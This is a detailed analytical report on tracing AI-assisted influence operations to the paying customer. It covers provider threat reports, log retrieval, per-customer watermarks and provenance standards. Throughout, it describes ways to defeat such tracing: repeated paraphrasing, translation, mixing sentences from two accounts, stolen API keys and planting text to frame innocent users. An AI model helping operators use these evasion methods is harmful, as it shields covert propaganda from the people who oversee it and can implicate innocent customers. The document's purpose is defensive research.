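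Paperwork was even more important in the Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", which it exposed in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but also to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content.

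Those reports exposed a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America and appeared to be led by a persona called Mia Clark. In them, the operators discussed staff wages and whom to hire or dismiss, so OpenAI concluded, as Johnson explains, that they probably ran the centre rather than just working for it or observing it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the local researchers seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that their employer was Russian. They could not have told a journalist who was paying them. Much of what they published was original research, so an AI detector would have found little to flag.

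In one report, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Peru while posing as Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some including a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators' updates to their bosses gave information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia.

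But OpenAI could not establish who the superior was. The operators asked about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation*). This may point to Politology, but outsiders might also study it or claim credit for its work, and OpenAI did not conclude that Politology was responsible.

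Journalists have traced Politology's finances further. Drawing on leaked internal documents, Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado report in *Russian agents Prigozhin's influence network taken over by the intelligence service* that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service funds the network through two front companies. If Dark Clark does belong to Politology, its ultimate funder is already publicly known, but the evidence came from a leak, not from any AI company's logs.

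A provider can also learn about operations carried out without its model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI then found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that also used ChatGPT to edit work reports.

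But the people who write internal reports have reasons to mislead their intended readers. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). BBS's dashboards showed millions of views that Anthropic could not verify. Claims about the client need the same caution. Suppose the content shop in the mining example asks a model to polish a proposal addressed to the mining company. The company might have ordered the work, or the shop might be hoping for a contract. Likewise, government officials may not have commissioned a file that names them as its intended recipients. Establishing who commissioned the work would require further evidence, such as a payment or a reply from the supposed client.

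### How far the operations spread

Companies rate the reach of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo later worked on investigations at Meta and then OpenAI. The scale has six categories:

1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its starting communities, or spreads to several communities on a single platform.
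3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outlets pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Most exposed operations receive low ratings. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the bottom of Category Three, because typical posts had few views but some of its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. It rated Bogus Bylines Category Four for its articles, almost a hundred of which appeared in about a dozen outlets, and Category Two for its social media comments. Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category Five. Johnson points to the fact-checks and official denials that Dark Clark's stories provoked.

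Dark Clark, rated the farthest-reaching of OpenAI's cases, relied heavily on human researchers, forged messages and journalists who picked up its stories. This suggests that searching for AI-written text is a limited way to trace propaganda. OpenAI might never have noticed the operators if they had written their reports in an ordinary word processor.

Companies do not seem to apply the scale consistently, so small differences between ratings mean little. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because it used several platforms but showed no sign of reaching real communities. It put the UAE campaign in Category Three because it ran across several platforms, but did not report that the campaign had reached real communities either. Anthropic also put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, though it found no evidence that the content spread beyond the channels that carried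 it.

The scale also works poorly for campaigns aimed at a few officials. The forty invented residents might never get beyond one social network, which would put them in Category One. If their comments persuaded the council to approve the mine, the campaign would arguably belong in Category Six, but someone would have to show that the comments caused the approval.

### How far to trust the findings

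The method relies heavily on careless operators. Anthropic could name the Iranian institutions partly because their staff kept mentioning them, but it could not name the Kenyan operator, who seems to have typed few identifying details. Operators also learn from public reports what to leave out. The people behind the Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) were already writing work reports about how to avoid exposure, though they wrote them with ChatGPT. A disciplined operator could keep client names out of every prompt, or do the paperwork with a model that runs on its own computer.

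Some of the carelessness may last, though. An influence operation with staff and a budget has to report to somebody, and people use AI models to write reports because it saves time. Getting employees to give up a convenient tool for their most tedious work is harder than getting them to turn on a VPN. Small commercial operators probably have less paperwork, which is one reason to expect their clients to remain harder to find.

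Nobody outside the company can check the most important evidence, which is the prompts and account records. Journalists can look up LKM's domains or read the articles under the Iranian bylines. OpenAI did not identify the publications that ran those articles, but NPR named two, the community section of Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. For the contents of the UAE instruction file, however, readers have to rely on Anthropic's description, and Anthropic's report prints no response from the UAE, LKM or BBS. Social networks were once more open, at least about content. From 2018, Twitter published archives of posts from state-linked accounts it had removed, so that outsiders could examine them. AI companies would find this harder to do because prompts can contain private information about uninvolved people.

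Anthropic's own reporting shows why a check is needed. Anthropic lists ghostwritten testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its summary of trends, but writes in its account of the UAE case that it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a loosely worded summary, but an outside reviewer would have asked about it before publication. The Central African case is easier to trust because All Eyes on Wagner started from its own evidence and independently confirmed who was involved.

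The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel examples of misuse, not typical ones. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Neither that total nor Anthropic's total of nine shows how many suspected operations the companies investigated, or how often they failed to identify anyone. A company might also prefer to publish cases that embarrass its government's rivals or its own critics. OpenAI drew that suspicion when it exposed a campaign against American data centres, on which its business depends. None of the nine operations Anthropic published originated in the United States, and an outsider cannot tell whether that reflects who misuses Claude, what Anthropic's detectors look for, or what it decides to publish.

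No one knows how many operations the companies miss, either. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices* reports that the researcher Darren Linvill, commenting on that campaign, doubted China would use OpenAI if it seriously wanted to influence the debate. Anthropic learned of the case it rated highest for spread, the daily radio broadcasts in the Central African Republic, from an outside tip and not from its own detectors, which is also some reason for concern. Providers could estimate part of what they miss by hiring people to run harmless imitation campaigns on their services and counting how many their investigators catch. This would give them a detection rate for their own models, though it wouldn't cover operators who use other models.

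## Can stored logs link a published text to an account?

AI companies' investigators usually start from a suspicious account and then look online for what it produced. The council in the mining example would instead have to start with two hundred published comments, without knowing which account generated them. A provider that searched its logs could probably trace a long, recent and lightly edited text to an account, but short comments are much harder to trace.

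### What a log entry holds

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider records the input, output, time, session and account for each request. A session groups the requests that belong to one conversation or task. Providers usually also hold network data, such as the internet address a request came from, and an account record with an email address and payment details.

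In the mining example, an entry might show that at 14:02 on 1 March an account asked for "forty short comments supporting the project" and received them. The payment details might include the content shop's name. The entry would not show where the comments went.

An investigator compares the logged output with the published post, reads the prompt to judge what the customer was trying to do, and checks the timestamp to confirm that the output came before the post.

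### Three ways to search

The quickest search uses a hash, a short string of characters that a formula computes from a text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so the provider can look up a post almost instantly, even among billions of entries. This would have been enough to trace the Sputnik Africa post that matched Claude's output word for word. But changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. The search also fails if the provider hashed the whole output and the content shop posted the forty comments separately. To match those, the provider would need a hash for each comment or sentence.

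Near-duplicate matching tolerates small edits. One common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, three words and counts how many runs two texts share. Suppose the model wrote "The mine will bring two hundred jobs to our valley" and the customer changed "two hundred" to "200". Together, the two versions contain eleven distinct runs, four of which appear in both, including "jobs to our". That overlap is enough to justify checking the match, although a real resident could easily have written the same sentence.

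If the shop rewrites the sentence as "Our valley stands to gain two hundred positions from the project", no three-word run survives. Semantic retrieval can still find a match because it compares meanings:

1. The provider runs every stored output through an encoder, a program that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
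2. It turns the suspicious post into a vector in the same way.
3. It compares the post's vector with each stored vector by computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.
4. It takes the highest score and reports a match if that score exceeds a chosen threshold.

In symbols, if $y'$ is the post's vector and $y_i$ is the vector of stored output number $i$, then

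$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{y' \cdot y_i}{|y'|\,|y_i|}$$

To attribute the post, the provider looks up the account attached to the highest-scoring output. A lower threshold catches more heavily reworded posts, but also more human writing that merely resembles a logged output.

### How well retrieval finds reworded text

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, after showing that rewording can defeat detectors that examine only the text. Their paraphrasing model, DIPPER, cut one detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. They tested retrieval on two databases of 15 million generated passages each, one modelled on Project Gutenberg books and the other on Wikipedia. With the threshold set so that 1% of human-written texts would match by mistake, retrieval found 97.3% of the paraphrased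 book passages and 80.4% of the paraphrased Wikipedia passages.

Those databases were small by a provider's standards. Krishna and colleagues conservatively put a popular chatbot's traffic at five million queries a day, which would fill a 15-million-entry database in three days. As the Wikipedia database grew from one million passages to 15 million, the detection rate fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. For book passages it fell by only one point, so the rate with billions of entries is hard to predict.

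BM25, an older search-engine formula, looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. It did better than the encoder, finding 95.2% of heavily reworded texts in one comparison against the encoder's 75.4%. Much of its success probably comes from names and unusual terms that a paraphraser leaves unchanged, so a comment that names a particular river or hydrologist should be easier to trace than one about jobs.

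The length of the text matters even more. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of paraphrased texts when it had only 20 words to search with. Its performance levelled off at about 50 words, but many fake comments are shorter than that.

The experiments measured detection, which is easier than attribution. A test counted as a success if the search correctly reported that the model had generated the text, even if the closest match was the wrong log entry. Suppose a landowner had used the same writing application for an honest letter supporting the mine. A search for one of the fake comments could return that letter and still count as a success, because the model did generate the comment, but the landowner would be falsely accused.

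Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, answered by running DIPPER repeatedly, each time on its previous output. They tested retrieval on 1,000 generated passages and 1,000 human-written ones. Retrieval caught almost all the generated passages after one round of paraphrasing, but its accuracy fell below 60% after five. Accuracy fell close to 50% when the researchers chose the paraphrase of each passage that the detector scored lowest. If that figure counts both halves of the test set, guessing would have done about as well. However, an operator would need to query the provider's search tool to choose paraphrases this way, and the provider can refuse access.

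Five rounds of paraphrasing took about 36 seconds per passage. Human raters judged that 61% of the fifth-round paraphrases kept all or most of the original's content, compared with 70% after the first round. That loss might bother someone trying to place a newspaper article, but it would hardly matter for a comment about a mine.

Later research on reworded text has mostly dealt with detectors that work without logs. *PADBen* (2025) tests such detectors on repeatedly paraphrased text. *ARB* (2026) cites work by Mady and colleagues in which almost perfect detectors lost 12 to 13 points on translated, summarised or paraphrased text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes a way to identify which model wrote a text while limiting false attributions, but it cannot identify the account. Nobody seems to have published a test of retrieval on a provider's real logs, so the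 2023 results remain the best guide.

### Text that someone plants in the log

Sadasivan and colleagues also found an easy way to make retrieval falsely flag human writing as AI-generated, and it worked every time they tried it. In their example, a teacher who wants to frame a student asks a model to paraphrase the student's essay. The provider stores the paraphrase, and a later search for the original essay finds it.

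The danger is smaller when the search returns an account, because that account would be the teacher's. To frame a particular customer, someone would need access to that customer's account. Dates can also rule out an output as the source, for example when a resident published a comment on Monday and the matching output dates from Tuesday.

People also put other people's words into logs innocently. A fact-checker might paste the two hundred comments into a model and ask it to correct the spelling before translating them. In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) ask when a text's appearance in a complete log should count as evidence. They point out that a model told to copy a passage will reproduce almost anything, including a page of *The Hobbit*. They therefore propose a condition called soundness, which requires that any text that existed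 before the log began have only a negligible chance of being attributed to the log's owner, even if someone deliberately tries to plant it.

To meet this condition, a provider would have to disregard any passage that the model was very likely to produce given the prompt. If the provider had stored the prompt, this would remove the fact-checker from the results. It could also remove a guilty customer. If the content shop's staff drafted the comments themselves and used the model only to fix the grammar, the prompt would largely determine the output, so the provider would disregard the match.

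### Why one match is weak evidence

Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a 1% false positive rate is "likely too high in practice". Suppose a social network asks a provider to check a million posts written without AI, along with the content shop's two hundred comments. At that rate, about 10,000 of the posts written without AI will match something in the log. If the search also finds 80% of the shop's comments, the provider gets about 10,160 matches, of which 160 are correct. With more than sixty wrong matches for every right one, the provider could not reasonably close an account because of a single match.

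Investigators can do much better if they have reason to think that several posts belong together, for instance because the same group of fake accounts published them. Suppose the million human-written posts fall into 100,000 groups of ten, and each post has an independent 1% chance of a false match. The table shows the results if the provider acts only when several posts in a group match. The last column assumes that the search finds a quarter of a real campaign's posts, slightly more than BM25 found with 20 words.

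| Matches required out of ten | Innocent groups flagged, out of 100,000 | Chance of flagging ten posts from a real campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,600 | 94% |
| 2 | about 430 | 76% |
| 3 | about 11 | 47% |
| 4 | about 0.2 | 22% |

Four matches would therefore be credible evidence, but if the provider had only ten short comments from each campaign, it would miss most campaigns. With ten longer texts from each and an 80% detection rate, it would miss almost none. If the council handed over all two hundred comments, even a 25% detection rate would produce about fifty matches, compared with about two by chance.

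The evidence is even stronger if the matches lead to the same account, because chance matches should be scattered across many customers. But larger accounts will have more chance matches. An account that holds 5% of the stored text would get roughly 5% of them, so the application maker, whose account carries every user's requests, would turn up far more often than a freelancer.

Errors are also not always independent. If forty real residents copied their comments from a campaign leaflet that someone had asked a model to polish, all forty comments could match the logged text.

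Checking timing can reduce the number of wrong matches. A 30-day log covers 720 hours, so if the provider searches only the hour before each post appeared, and chance matches are spread evenly through the month, the 10,000 wrong matches fall to about 14. The real reduction would be smaller, because many people ask models about a mine on the day of a hearing. A one-hour search would also miss an operator who schedules posts a week ahead. A repeated interval is better evidence than a single short one. If a dozen comments each appeared four minutes after a matching output, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

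Chocron and colleagues use a different kind of search, which combines several signals with a narrow time window. An authorised investigator plants distinctive material where an AI agent (a model that acts with little supervision) will read it, then asks the provider which account's requests contained it. If the forty residents answered replies automatically, a moderator could ask one of them about an invented permit number, and the provider could search the next few minutes of its log for that number.

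An operator could strip out such codes, so the researchers also planted combinations of ordinary features, such as the style or topic of a message. When they planted nine features in a conversation and required six to match, they found 79.0% of the marked conversations and wrongly flagged 0.20% of the others. If 100,000 other conversations were active, that error rate would still produce 200 false candidates, so the researchers treat the result as a list for staff to review. The test conversations were synthetic, and the method cannot trace an old comment whose author never replies to anyone.

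### When the entry has expired

Suppose the content shop generated a comment on 1 March and the provider deleted the log entry 30 days later, on 31 March. If a journalist finds the comment on 30 May, the entry has been gone for 60 days, and even a good search of the logs won't find it.

If the provider finds no match in its logs, it can report only that, which doesn't clear anyone. The log entry may have expired, the customer may have had zero data retention, or the text may have come from another provider, an open-weight model or a person.

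If the campaign is still running on 30 May, the journalist can ask the provider to search for the fake residents' newest comments instead, since the log goes back to 30 April. If those lead to an account, the residents' names connect the March comment to it. That link is an inference, because the shop may have used a different model in March, or a different shop may have been running the fake residents then. This method also requires the campaign to last longer than the retention window, and a council consultation might be over in six weeks.

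Storage costs are too low to explain why providers keep text only briefly. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's output would take up about five terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. Privacy and commercial confidentiality are more serious obstacles to keeping text longer.

### From the account to a person

A long match comes close to proving that an account generated a text, if the output came before the post and the prompt didn't already contain the text. It doesn't prove who published the text or who ordered it. A lecturer might generate sample propaganda for a class and put it on a course website, from which the content shop copies it. The log would correctly identify the lecturer's account, even though the lecturer had nothing to do with the campaign. A real resident might also see one of the fake comments, agree with it and repost it under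 her own name.

Many people may share one account, as the application maker's users do, but some arrangements are much harder to trace. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbot access into services other programs can use, mostly against the providers' rules. Of these projects, 93% began in 2026. On 19.1% of the 1,588 routes that the researchers traced to a model, the software could select or rotate among accounts. One person's comments could therefore be spread over several accounts that also carried strangers' requests, which weakens the test of whether all the matches lead to the same account.

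The account holder may also be the victim of a theft. Customers' programs connect to a provider using an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and anyone who obtains the key can generate text in the customer's name. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a theft from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Attackers took a key in March 2026 and used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks. If they had used the key to write propaganda, the provider's log would have linked the text to METR's account.

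Stealing access to LLM accounts is common enough to have a name, "LLMjacking", and Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen credentials. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that the victims include banks, retailers and transport companies. Thieves also use stolen access to set up proxy services, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, so the person who typed a prompt may be the thief's customer and may not know who the account holder is.

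Customers can expose their keys without a break-in. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 520 AI agent add-ons that put credentials at risk, most often through debugging messages that developers had left in.

Heavy use of a stolen account eventually shows up on the bill, but two hundred short comments would probably cost no more than a dollar or two, and the account holder might never notice. Before naming a customer, a provider should therefore compare the matching requests with the account's usual internet addresses, working hours and type of work. A sudden change suggests a thief, but requests that fit the usual pattern do not prove that the customer approved the job, because an employee could have made them privately at the same desk.

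## Can a hidden mark in the output identify the customer?

A provider can't use its logs to identify the customer once it has deleted the relevant entry. A per-customer watermark would avoid this problem because the evidence is in the text itself. The provider would need to keep each customer's secret key, but not the text they generated. No provider has announced a per-customer watermark for text, although several now use a simpler one that shows only whose model wrote the text.

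### How the mark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark replaces this pick with one that looks random but depends on a secret key. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, adapts a rule that Aaronson and Kirchner devised in 2023, giving each customer a different key:

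1. The software combines the customer's key with the last few tokens and uses the result to start a random number generator. The same key and tokens always produce the same numbers.
2. The generator gives each candidate token $v$ a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1.
3. If $p_v$ is the probability that the model gave to token $v$, the software picks the token

$$x = \arg\max_v \; r_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose the model is completing "The mine will bring" and gives "jobs" a probability of 50%, "work" 30% and "employment" 20%. The content shop's key produces the numbers 0.40, 0.90 and 0.70. Raising each to the power $1/p_v$ gives 0.16, 0.70 and 0.17, so the software picks "work", which has the highest result. Another customer's key might have led to "jobs". Across many keys, each word still comes up as often as its probability implies, so a reader sees nothing odd.

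To test a published text of $T$ tokens against a customer's key, the detector regenerates the numbers and computes

$$s = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\left(1 - r_{x_t}\right)$$

where $r_{x_t}$ is the number that the key gives to the token at position $t$. With the content shop's key, "work" adds 2.3 to the score. With an unrelated key, a token adds 1 on average, so a 100-token text should score about 100. The detector repeats this for every customer's key and names the customer with the most convincing score, provided that it passes a threshold.

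The mark depends on the model having a real choice of next token. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, where the next token is almost certain to be the start of "Principia". A comment full of permit numbers and place names would therefore carry a weaker mark than one about hopes for the valley.

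Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, assign each user a string of bits (zeros and ones) instead. The provider hides the string in everything the user generates. A decoder later extracts a string from the published content and compares it with every user's string. If $w_i$ is user $i$'s string, $w'$ is the extracted one and each has $n$ bits, their similarity is

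$$BA(w', w_i) = \frac{\text{number of matching bits}}{n}$$

The provider attributes the content to the user whose string best matches the mark, but only if enough bits match. Jiang and colleagues usually set this threshold at 90% in their experiments, which allows up to six wrong bits out of 64. Users therefore need strings that differ widely. When 100,000 users were given random strings, the most similar pairs agreed on 56 of the 64 bits. Choosing each new string to be unlike the existing ones reduced that to 47.

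Like a log, either mark would normally lead only to the provider's direct customer, which in the mining example is the application maker.

### Why more customers mean more false matches

Suppose a comment that a person wrote has a probability $p$ of matching any one customer's key by chance. It then has a probability of $1-p$ of not matching that customer, and $(1-p)^N$ of matching none of $N$ customers, if the matches are independent. The chance that it matches at least one innocent customer is therefore

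$$1-(1-p)^N \approx Np \quad \text{when } Np \text{ is small}$$

A test that is wrong once in a million times sounds safe. But with 100,000 customers, $Np$ is 0.1 and the exact chance is 9.5%, so almost one human-written comment in ten would point to somebody. With 100 million customers, the average human-written comment would match about a hundred of them. To keep the overall chance at one in a million, the provider needs a much stricter test for each customer:

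| Customers | Bits needed to number them | Chance of some false match if p is one in a million | p needed for an overall chance of one in a million | Approximate length of text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 | 9.5% | One in 100 billion | 200 tokens |
| 100 million | 27 | Practically 100% | One in 100 trillion | 250 tokens |

The lengths are rough estimates from another of Fernandez's experiments, in which a fairly strong mark reached a $p$-value of one in a million after about 100 tokens. The estimates assume that nobody has edited the text and that evidence builds up steadily with length.

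A 280-character social media post has about 60 tokens. At that length, an unrelated customer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching the post as well as the real customer does. This is about 12 bits of evidence, too little to identify one customer among 100,000, because about 20 others would match as well by chance. Among 100 million customers, about 20,000 would.

As with log searches, investigators can get around this by scoring related posts together. Five posts contain about 300 tokens, which should be enough even with 100 million customers. But including comments by real residents by mistake would weaken the evidence.

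A provider could also use a stronger mark, but that can make the writing worse. In *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues study marks that favour part of the vocabulary at each step. Favouring a smaller part makes the hidden message easier to read but leaves the model with fewer suitable words. Their own method always favours at least half the vocabulary, and they report better text and more accurate decoding than with earlier methods. They note that some earlier decoders have to try every possible message. A 27-bit message would require about 134 million tries per text.

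It is also hard to confirm that $p$ is as small as the mathematics suggests. Fernandez ran a million tests of each setting on Wikipedia passages and found far more false matches than the usual formula predicted. In one case, a list of insect species that no watermarked model had written appeared to have less than a one in $10^{20}$ chance of matching by accident. The list repeated the same formatting on every line, and the detector counted each repetition as new evidence. Counting repeated patterns only once and using more exact formulas largely fixed the problem. But a million tests can't confirm an error rate of one in 100 trillion, so a provider with 100 million customers would have to rely on the theory.

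At that scale, a small bias in the extracted bits makes false matches much more likely. Jiang and colleagues calculate that with 100 million users and 64-bit strings, up to 6% of content that the service did not generate could match some user. They assume that each extracted bit has up to a 55% chance of matching a given user's bit. If that chance were exactly 50%, the same formula would give about 0.05%, less than a hundredth as much.

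### How well tracing works on unaltered text

Fernandez simulated 1,000 users, each of whom generated 100 texts averaging 149 tokens with a small language model. To test tracing among more users, Fernandez added the keys of imaginary users who had written nothing. With 100,000 users and an overall false positive rate of one in a million, the detector traced about half of the unaltered texts. When a text passed the threshold, the detector always identified the right user.

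The failures left texts untraced and did not implicate other users, which is encouraging for anyone worried about false accusations. But the experiment dates from 2023, and the texts were several times as long as a typical fake comment. A newer model whose next word is more predictable would also leave less room for a mark.

If a provider uses customer marks to determine both whether its model wrote a text and for whom, false detections increase with the number of customers. In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) try to prevent this with a "dual watermark" that separates the two tasks. A calculation based on the preceding tokens assigns each new token either to a general mark, which is the same for everyone, or to the customer's mark. The detector looks for the general mark first, which requires only one test however many customers there are.

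With 1,000 customer identities, the dual watermark reduced false positives from 23.1% to 10.9%. A hybrid version, which also requires a strong match with a customer's mark, reduced them to 9.2%. But because the dual watermark uses fewer tokens for the customer's mark, the share of texts that the detector handled entirely correctly, including naming the right customer, fell from 75.4% to 71.5%. When Fu and Russell raised the number of identities from 20 to 2,000, false positives rose from 17.8% to 29.5% under the older approach, with no such rise under the hybrid.

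A 9% false positive rate is still far too high to justify accusing anyone. Fu and Russell tuned their thresholds on sample texts, whereas Fernandez fixed a very low error rate in advance and accepted more misses. The dual watermark also mainly protects people who wrote their own text. Once the general mark shows that a model wrote a comment, the detector must still match it to one of the customers, and a short comment may not contain enough evidence to do that correctly.

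### What breaks the mark

The content shop could ask another company's model to reword the comments. Changing a token removes its contribution to the score and changes the random numbers for the tokens that follow. In Fernandez's tracing experiment, the random numbers for each token depended on the previous four tokens. Replacing 30% of tokens at random would leave only about 17% of positions with both the original token and the original four before it.

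With those settings, Fernandez found that this random replacement cut the detection rate from 71% to 6% for Aaronson and Kirchner's method, and from 76% to 3% for a method that favours part of the vocabulary. These rates are for detecting a single mark, which is easier than choosing among customers. Making each pick depend on only one earlier token helped, but detection still fell to 20% and 30% respectively, and the model became more likely to repeat itself.

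Jiang and colleagues also tested paraphrasing on a text mark that uses bit strings. Without special training, detection and attribution both fell to almost zero, but training the decoder on paraphrased examples helped. Fu and Russell report that their marks were still recognisable after paraphrasing, but with error rates too high for the marks to serve as proof.

Translation should damage the mark even more, because it replaces nearly every token. If the shop generates comments in English with one provider's model and translates them into Spanish with another's, the Spanish text could carry only the second provider's mark. That mark might still lead to the shop, but through the account used for the translation. An operator who translates with an open-weight model can leave the mark out, because they control the software that picks the tokens.

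Forgery is more dangerous than removal because it can implicate an innocent customer. *On the Role and Future of AIGC Watermarking* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an attack that makes the detector read a message the attacker chose. Anyone who has a customer's key can do this easily by generating text with it, so a provider that lets outsiders check for marks has to keep the keys from them. Forgery without inside knowledge seems harder, at least for images. Jiang and colleagues tried one published attack on 1,000 images against three recent marking methods, and it never succeeded.

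But an attacker may not need to forge a mark, since someone with a stolen API key can generate text that carries the victim's genuine one. Many companies also run public chatbots on their own accounts. If a haulage firm near the mine has one, an opponent of the project could get it to write clumsy comments in the mine's favour and post them under false names, and the mark would identify the firm as the customer.

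Customers can also combine their marked copies, an attack that researchers call collusion. In *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on five systems that hide a user's identity in a recording. They averaged the sound waves of copies of the same ten-second speech recordings, each copy marked for a different simulated user. Averaging just two copies defeated tracing in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials, with little loss of quality.

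Two random 16-bit identities differ in about eight places. If the decoder returns either user's bit at each of those places, it can produce 256 identities, only two of which belong to the people who made the recording. The rest belong to other users or to nobody.

In a harder version of the attack, Liu and colleagues tried to make the decoder name a chosen innocent user. They succeeded in 92.3% of attempts on the most vulnerable system, but in only about 1% on two others. The attackers had eight copies, knew the identities hidden in them, and aimed at the ten easiest targets in each trial, so the result does not show that they could frame any user. Rejecting results with unusual confidence scores reduced the success rate to 4.4% or less on every system, while still accepting about 95% of honest copies.

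Nobody can average two texts this way, but the shop could alternate sentences from two accounts. If every customer has an independent key, this weakens the evidence against both accounts without implicating a third. Identifying customers by bit strings is riskier, because a decoder could combine bits from both accounts' sentences into a third customer's string.

### Which providers mark text now

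Google has marked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its own mark on Google's method, SynthID-Text. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide to Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 and plans to add it to older ones, according to *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026).

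Anthropic acknowledges that the mark may fail on short or factual passages, as Kanchwala notes in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that the mark can also appear in writing by people who used Claude only for editing. A resident who wrote a sincere letter and had Claude edit it could therefore look like someone who had a model write the whole letter.

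OpenAI announced its text watermark in October 2026, in response to European rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The watermark covers text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, but businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models can choose whether to use it (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). If the content shop's writing application ran on an OpenAI model, the two hundred comments would carry no watermark unless the application maker had turned it on.

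None of the three companies has announced a text mark that encodes the customer. A provider could add one with existing methods, since Fernandez shows that using a different key for each customer turns a general mark into a customer mark. But for this to work, the mark would have to be much easier to detect, or the texts much longer. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words reduces that to 17%.

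Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much text it would take to identify a customer. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 customers, gave each a mark as strong as the one it uses now, and accepted an overall false match rate of one in a million. To trace 80% of unedited texts, it would need about 1,100 tokens from each, or more than 800 words. If someone had changed a quarter of the words, it would need about 6,000 tokens. A single comment about the mine would be much too short in either case. Two hundred comments of 40 tokens each would provide 8,000 tokens, which might be enough if they all came from one account and investigators scored them together.

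## Do provenance standards and labelling laws name the customer?

Provenance metadata in an image file has room for a customer's full name, address and company number, unlike a text watermark, which has limited space. The standards and laws in force in December 2026 don't require any of these details. They mostly identify the tool, and often the provider, and even that information is easily lost on the way to a social network.

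### How Content Credentials work

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021. It calls its signed records Content Credentials, or "manifests" in technical documents. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) describes how a piece of software or a camera makes one:

1. The software writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. They record actions such as "created" and can include a thumbnail or camera details.
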